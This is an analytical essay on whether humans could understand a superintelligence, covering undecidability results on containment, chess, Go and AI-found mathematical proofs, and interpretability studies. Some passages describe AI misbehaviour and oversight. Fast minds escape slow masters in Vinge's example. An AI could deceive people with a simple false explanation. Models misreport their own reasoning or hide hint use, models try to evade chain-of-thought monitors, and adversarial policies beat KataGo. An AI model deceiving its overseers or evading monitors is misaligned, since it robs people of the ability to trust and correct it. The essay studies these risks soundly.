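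Vinge's essay had already made the distinction between "weak" and "strong" that Bostrom used in the 1998 e-mail discussion. Vinge described weak superhumanity as a human-like mind that runs faster, and strong superhumanity as something more, though he found it hard to say what. He also used the example of the speeded-up dog, doubting that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

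A weakly superhuman mind could still be dangerous. Vinge asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoners would surely find a way out over years of their own time. The masters might be able to understand every step of the plan, but they would think too slowly to follow it before the prisoners escaped.

The philosopher Colin McGinn calls the dog's predicament cognitive closure. A mind is cognitively closed to something if it can never form the concepts needed to understand that thing, however long it thinks. McGinn argued that people may be cognitively closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness.

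If a superintelligence used concepts that humans cannot grasp, even a patient teacher could not explain them to us. But the comparison with animals does not show that such concepts exist. A dog can't wonder what algebra is, whereas people can ask about things they don't understand and use symbols to reason about things they can't picture, such as a space with ten dimensions. A question that no one has answered for centuries could be beyond human understanding or just very hard, and we may have no way to tell which.

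### Can an explanation be both accurate and simple?

Yampolskiy's argument about explanation relies on the size of a complete explanation, so it doesn't need closed concepts. Suppose a neural network decides whether to approve mortgages using 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists every fact and every weight in the network is accurate but useless to a person. One that mentions only the two most important facts is easy to follow, but it leaves out the other 98, which also counted and might have changed the decision. Yampolskiy concludes that, for some decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible.

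Yampolskiy argues that even a clever summary cannot always solve this problem, because no method can shorten every string of N binary digits without losing information. There are 2^N such strings and only 2^N − 1 shorter ones. This compression result is correct, but it shows only that some strings, those without a pattern, resist compression. Good decisions usually depend on patterns, so short explanations may exist for many of them.

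Human explanations are also never completely accurate. A doctor who explains a diagnosis leaves out nearly everything that happened in the doctor's brain, and the patient can still use the explanation. The missing details matter only if they would have changed the patient's mind.

Yampolskiy's other arguments for incomprehensibility are weaker. One is that a human mind has a finite number of states, so it can't fully understand a mind with more. But a mind does not need a separate state for each state of the thing it understands. A child can understand a counter that runs up to a number a thousand digits long, for example. Yampolskiy also suggests that people could not grasp any concept that required an IQ above 250, since nobody has scored that high. But IQ scores compare people with one another and do not measure how difficult a concept is.

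A more serious worry is that an AI that knew its audience well could deceive them with an explanation that was simple, convincing and false. People who couldn't follow the accurate explanation would have trouble telling an honest summary from a lie.

### What the undecidability theorems prove

Computer science seems to offer a firmer limit. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that no program could reliably decide whether a superintelligence will harm people. Their proof uses the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can take any program and any input and always say correctly whether the program will eventually stop. The argument runs:

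1. Suppose that someone has a perfect harm-checker, which gives the right answer for every program and input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and, if T stops, then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops.
4. The harm-checker could therefore solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, the harm-checker cannot exist.

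The proof is valid, but it concerns a checker that has to be right about every possible program. Anyone who reads a program that prints "hello" and stops can see that it is harmless, even though the general problem is undecidable. The theorem therefore does not show that any given superintelligence would be dangerous, or that nobody could prove it safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues connect the theorem to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program on any input. An ordinary laptop can do that too, apart from its limited memory. They acknowledge that billions of devices run software without a formal guarantee, and that people are confident in practice that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable because of how much a superintelligence could do, but the theorem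 adds little support for it.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that is allowed to answer "don't know". Such a checker could block every program that it couldn't prove safe. It would never approve a harmful program, but it would also block many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues think the programs that people can verify formally are too restricted for problems such as epidemics and climate change, which are the main reason to want a superintelligence.

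*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers instead build an AI from parts they have already proved safe. The paper points out that a simple neural network always stops after a fixed number of calculations. In principle, someone could therefore test it on every possible input. But a prompt of 40 characters, at eight bits each, has about 2 × 10^96 possible values, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Testing them all is impossible in practice, even though the problem is decidable. An undecidable problem, meanwhile, can still have many cases that are easy to solve.

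Melo and colleagues also propose a filter that examines each output and replaces a bad one with a harmless default. The filter would work if someone could write down exactly what counts as bad, which they agree is the main difficulty. If the network runs in a loop, as it does in AI agents, it is no longer guaranteed to stop unless developers limit the number of steps.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the claim by Alfonseca and colleagues that we might not even know when a superintelligence had arrived. Their claim rests on Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. The theorem covers only properties that depend entirely on inputs and outputs. Fox argues that intelligence also depends on speed, since nobody would call a program intelligent if it took a billion years to answer.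 Containment may also depend on how a program runs, because a machine could write a secret into its memory, where someone might read it, and erase it before answering. If Fox is right, Rice's theorem does not show that either intelligence or containment is undecidable, though Fox still suspects that containment is.

### Deutsch: people can understand anything that can be explained

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that no mind could be permanently beyond human understanding. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that all thinking is computation, and that a computer with a certain basic set of operations can carry out any computation that another computer can. He holds that human brains have that set, so people can think anything that an AI can, limited only by speed and memory, which technology can increase.

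The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes an earlier reply by Deutsch to the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can help us, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He considers it an appeal to the supernatural to claim that no amount of either would be enough.

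That last charge is unfair, because every other animal has such limits and nothing about them is supernatural. Deutsch's main claim is that humans crossed a threshold when they became able to create explanations, and that there is no higher threshold. A participant in the discussion points out that this is hard to test, because if there were something no human could think of, no human would have thought of it.

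In the interview *David Deutsch*, Patel asks whether the theory even holds among people, since more than a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level on a national literacy survey. Deutsch replies that, brain damage aside, the difference is in software, by which he means things like knowledge, interests and culture. He says the low scorers could learn quantum computing if they also learned the culture it belongs to. Patel objects that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, which suggests that hardware matters. Deutsch suspects the similarity has some other cause that nobody has measured. Even if he is right, people who could understand something after years of re-education may not understand it in time to make a decision.

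The limits of human speed and memory may also be decisive in practice. If matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second, as Carlsmith estimated, a person doing one operation a second with a pencil, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years to work through one second of thought. Similarly, someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through about 2.2 billion words in 50 years. A mind that wrote a million times faster than that person reads would produce as many words in less than nine minutes.

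Deutsch would answer that we could speed up our own thinking with the same technology. Even if we could, the people who understood the superintelligence would then be close to superintelligent themselves. Another participant in the online discussion accepts that an upgraded version of themselves might understand anything, but doubts that it could explain what it knew to their present self.

The other main reply is that a universal machine need not understand what it computes. A young child could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic correctly without knowing what they were for. A more famous example is the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The person and the rulebook together might count as understanding Chinese, but the person still would not understand it.

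This reply exposes a gap in Deutsch's argument. The theory of computation supports the claim that a brain with enough time and memory could run any program, but not the further claim that a person can form any concept. That further claim is a conjecture about how human minds work. It may be true, and the success of science counts in its favour.

### Checking an answer instead of finding it

People could use much of what a superintelligence produced without matching its abilities, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Finding the two primes that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 is correct takes only a few seconds. Yampolskiy agrees that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating it, though he warns that both could be beyond the cleverest human.

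Some answers are hard to check. It is easy to confirm that a chess position is checkmate, but proving that an opening move is the best one would mean searching an astronomical number of games. Calculation alone can't show that a drug will be safe for 20 years. A check also covers only what it tests, so a chip could pass every speed test and still have a hidden function. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct without showing anyone why the theorem is true. Only evidence can show how often people later work out the reason, and they have already studied some superhuman results.

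### How understandable each route's result would be

The table applies the five kinds of understanding to three possible results. The entries are judgements, since none of these minds exists.

| | One fast emulation | Emulations merged into one mind | AI after many rounds of redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | those of a known person, at first | a mixture that might match no member's | uncertain, unless every redesign preserved them |
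| Next action | partly predictable from the person's character | harder to predict | predictable mainly where most goals call for the same action |
| Reasoning | human, but too much to read | partly in signals that have no translation | possibly in concepts that no human has |
| Products | explainable, given time | explainable in part | sometimes checkable without being explainable |
| Inner workings | a copied brain, perhaps still poorly understood | copied brains with new connections | a design that no human made |

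A single fast emulation would be weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense, and the easiest superintelligence to understand. At five times human speed, the estimated maximum for current hardware, 15 people reading in eight-hour shifts could keep up with everything it wrote. At a million times human speed, it could do 900 years of thinking in one working day, about the time between medieval and modern science. But teenagers learn in a few years some of the mathematics that took centuries to discover, because a teacher can leave out the mistakes. The operators could run a second copy slowly to teach them, though they would still be learning about decisions the fast copy had made long before.

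If networked emulations communicated only by talking, they would leave a record in human language that investigators could sample. Each member could also explain its own part of a project even if nobody understood the whole, as already happens in large companies.

Merging the members' brains would remove that record. Vinge thought the essential features of strong superhumanity included copying and merging pieces of a self and communicating far faster than speech. Brains have no common format for their concepts, so an outsider with a perfect recording of the traffic between the merged brains might learn nothing from it. The merged mind could still describe its conclusions in words, but people would have to trust that the description was faithful.

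An AI many generations removed from human design would probably be the hardest to understand. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the point about Deep Blue to agents that build their own successors. Each designer has to approve a more capable successor without knowing exactly what it will do, so human engineers could understand the first system well and have only indirect knowledge of the fiftieth. Small risks would also add up. If each redesign had a 99% chance of preserving the original goals, and nobody corrected the failures, the goals would have about a 61% chance of surviving the 49 generations in Chalmers's example.

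Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can decide, for self-modifying systems in general, whether a safety property that holds now will survive the next modification. Using a second AI as a supervisor doesn't avoid the problem, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself need auditing. Like the harm theorem, this result rules out a method that works for every system, but it doesn't rule out checking each new version separately. Such checks would be practical if each version took six months to produce, but probably not if it took an afternoon.

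Developers could try to keep later generations of a self-improving AI understandable by accepting only designs that people can follow. Yampolskiy warns that an AI restricted to decisions it can explain will sometimes have to reject better ones. A company that expected its rivals to ignore the restriction would be under pressure to drop it.

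## Evidence from AI results that people have tried to understand

Programs overtook the best chess and Go players years ago, and in 2026 AI began to settle famous open problems in mathematics. People have studied the results in all three fields, and their work provides some evidence about how often humans can explain what a superhuman system has found and how long that takes.

### Learning from chess and Go programs

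DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy, so it should be more likely than other chess programs to have ideas that people lack. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) searched its neural network for such ideas and tried to teach them to four of the world's top grandmasters.

The researchers represented each concept as a pattern of activity in the network. They kept only concepts that a second AI could learn from examples and that they judged to be new by comparing AlphaZero's games mathematically with human ones. The grandmasters then solved some chess positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions along with part of the search behind them, and solved new positions that used the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

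This is encouraging, because AlphaZero developed its ideas without human teaching and people could still learn them. But four players is a very small sample, and the study compared them with their own earlier scores, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable, because the first filter removed any concept that another AI couldn't learn from examples. AlphaZero couldn't explain why its moves worked, so the players had to work that out in a fixed amount of study time.

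Go offers evidence on a much larger scale. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a Go program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, the professionals' moves improved, and they more often played moves nobody had tried before. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, found that the gains were largest early in the game. Early moves are the easiest to memorise, so some players may have copied the programs' openings without understanding them.

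People also missed a serious weakness in the programs despite studying their moves for years. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat that KataGo failed to detect. Human experts could learn the trick and win with it unaided. People had learned a great deal from superhuman Go programs but still knew little about how the programs would behave in unusual positions.

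### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The conjecture is that if such a map is reversible near every point, so that two inputs very close together never give the same output, then it is reversible everywhere. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it independently with proof software. They report that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample.

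The formula fits on three lines. School arithmetic is enough to confirm that it sends three different points to the same place, and a short calculation shows that it is reversible near every point. So people knew almost at once that the conjecture was false, but they could not tell from the formula why such a map should exist. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), dated the next day, the mathematician Terence Tao points out that about 1,300 coefficients all have to cancel to zero. Each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, so a random search would be very unlikely to find a map that works.

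Tao's explanation starts from multiplication. A linear expression times a quadratic one gives a cubic, and (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) comes from three such pairs, because any of its factors could be the linear one. The cubic alone doesn't show which pair produced it, so the multiplication isn't reversible as a whole. But it is reversible locally. If the linear factor is x − 1 and both expressions change very slightly, that factor's root stays close to 1, which identifies it in the new cubic.

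The pairs occupy a space with too many dimensions, so the last step is to find a three-dimensional slice that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao proves by calculation that one kind of slice works, but he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why.

Apart from that step, the understanding is thorough, since a reader who starts from the multiplication idea can rebuild Fable's formula, up to simple changes of variable. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, gets less far, explaining which terms appear in the formula but not the numbers in front of them. AI also helped with the explanation. Tao discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations.

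### Two proofs about the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value.

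On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had worked through the proof within two weeks. It uses hidden connections between old concepts, although the experts had long expected that a proof would need new ones. It also relies partly on techniques that two of the experts, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, had pioneered, which must have made it easier for them to follow.

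The proof of the full hypothesis has been much harder to understand. Alpöge, working with Claude, released it on 20 November without a readable paper. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

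Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers established in about a day that the proof is correct:

1. They confirmed that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it, because it was part of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
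3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code is exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

None of these checks required anyone to understand the argument. By late November, mathematicians had mostly just identified which parts of their subject it uses. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that the argument seemed to need the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large set of links between number theory and other fields. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, collected other early reactions. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument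 draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that it will take years to distill its ideas.

*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version of the proof runs to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had earlier said more than 250,000, but later admitted that this was a joke. Alpöge suspects that most of the material is unnecessary. At 20 pages a day, which is fast for research mathematics, reading it all would take more than eight years. It may contain a much shorter proof, but a person or an AI would have to find it.

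A readable version might not solve the problem. OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations came with both a written proof and a Lean proof. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two do not correspond. People could therefore study the written proof while relying on a computer check of a different argument.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, so an unreadable one doesn't count. This definition seems too strict, because the Lean code leaves no serious doubt that the hypothesis is true, and mathematicians can now build on the result. Their complaint about insight is stronger, since mathematicians often value a hard problem for the methods they invent while trying to solve it. Tao (2026) had warned in early September that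 an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might arrive in a form that spoiled the problem as a source of further advances.

### A human proof that was already too long

Long before AI wrote any proofs, mathematicians relied on some that almost nobody could read in full. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Four experts later wrote a 350-page overview of the proof. *Big mathematics*, by Remmert and Waldecker, uses the history of the classification to examine how much mathematicians depend on trust and consensus.

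The trust was mostly justified. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean, which took 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code. Most of the errors they found in the published work were minor, such as misprints, but the Lean proof departed from it significantly in 34 places. The most serious departure concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for this theorem and had to use a different one.

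Axiom's version of the classification is two and a half times as long as the Riemann proof, yet people understand the classification far better because they had the ideas first. Each part of the original proof had at least one person who understood it well enough to write it down, and specialists could explain the parts to one another. The Riemann proof may contain parts that no person has ever thought through. Mathematicians could eventually divide it up and write an overview in the same way, but they would be starting from code.

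Axiom's work adds little to knowledge of why the classification is true, although it produced one new result in group theory. Its main benefits are certainty and a list of the places where the experts' understanding was wrong.

### Making authors explain themselves

The theoretical computer science conference STOC required authors submitting papers for 2027 to include a video explaining their work. It did so because, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier for people to write papers on important problems that they don't understand. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* says the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show at least one author speaking. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper just because the talk is poor.

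The rule is a reasonable test of whether at least one person understands a result. An author who learned the explanation from an AI could still pass, but that would serve the rule's purpose, which is for someone to be able to answer questions. It is less certain that reviewers can keep up. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and STOC lists 1,665 for 2027. Reviewers do not have to watch any of the videos, and watching a 25-minute video for each submission would take almost 700 hours.

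OpenAI faced no such condition when it published its October results. The mathematician Huiberts argues in *This is normal bad work* (2026) that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to say which steps are new and which are well known. She criticises OpenAI for spreading 372 results (by her count) over 719 files without properly crediting ideas. Some authors do this work. Tao (2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster spent weeks reworking AI-assisted arguments about fluid equations into an acceptable form. Tao learned some of the key ideas from Buckmaster over the phone.

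### Looking inside the models

People can study a proof without knowing anything about the system that found it. Interpretability researchers try to understand the system itself, and so far they have explained much less.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with simpler components that people could interpret, then traced how those components affected one another as the model answered particular prompts. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, it captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work.

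In one of their examples, the model added 36 and 59 correctly, using one path to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out the last digit exactly. When the researchers asked for its method, it gave a clear description of carrying the one, as taught in school, but it had not used that method.

The steps that reasoning models write out don't always show how they reached their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time.

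Written reasoning is more reliable when a model can't do the task without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models needed substantial help to hide their reasoning on hard tasks. This protection could weaken as models improve, because a more capable model can do harder tasks without writing out its reasoning. All three studies used models that are now well behind the best, so their percentages may not apply to current systems.

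### Is understanding falling behind?

None of the mathematical results required a concept that people have been unable to form, so there is no sign yet of the cognitive closure McGinn described. But this is a weak test because the models learned from human mathematics. AlphaZero is a better test because it taught itself chess, although Schut and colleagues had already filtered out its least teachable ideas.

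Games and mathematics are also unusually good places to learn from a superhuman system, because the rules are fixed and a game's result or a proof checker can show who was right. A superintelligence would give advice on matters such as economic policy too, where the outcome might take years to appear and have many causes. It might also deceive people, which AlphaZero had no means of doing.

In one respect, these cases may make the problem look harder than it would be. AlphaZero could not talk, so the grandmasters had to infer its ideas from examples. A superintelligence could answer questions, choose better examples and rewrite a proof for each reader, so if it was honest, it could teach far better than any system in these studies.

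The time people need to explain an AI result has varied widely. Tao explained the Jacobian counterexample in about a day, and experts explained the quasi-Riemann proof in about two weeks, but the Riemann proof may take years. Three results that differ so much in difficulty are not enough to establish a trend.

The number of results is clearer evidence. If each of OpenAI's 377 October results took two weeks of work, a single team would need more than 14 years to explain them all. There are many teams, and many of the results may not be worth explaining, but the number of experts cannot grow as fast as the number of proofs. Overall, understanding in mathematics is therefore already falling behind, though people may still be able to understand most of the results they choose to study.

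AI might help people catch up. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) proposed a project in October that would use AI to improve human understanding of mathematics instead of replacing it. A good test of such projects would be whether people could use an idea from an AI proof to solve a different problem by themselves.

A backlog of unexplained results would be more dangerous in AI research, where AI systems already do much of the work, than in mathematics. A theorem stays true even if nobody understands why, but a change that improves a model on every test may still make it behave badly in a situation nobody tested.
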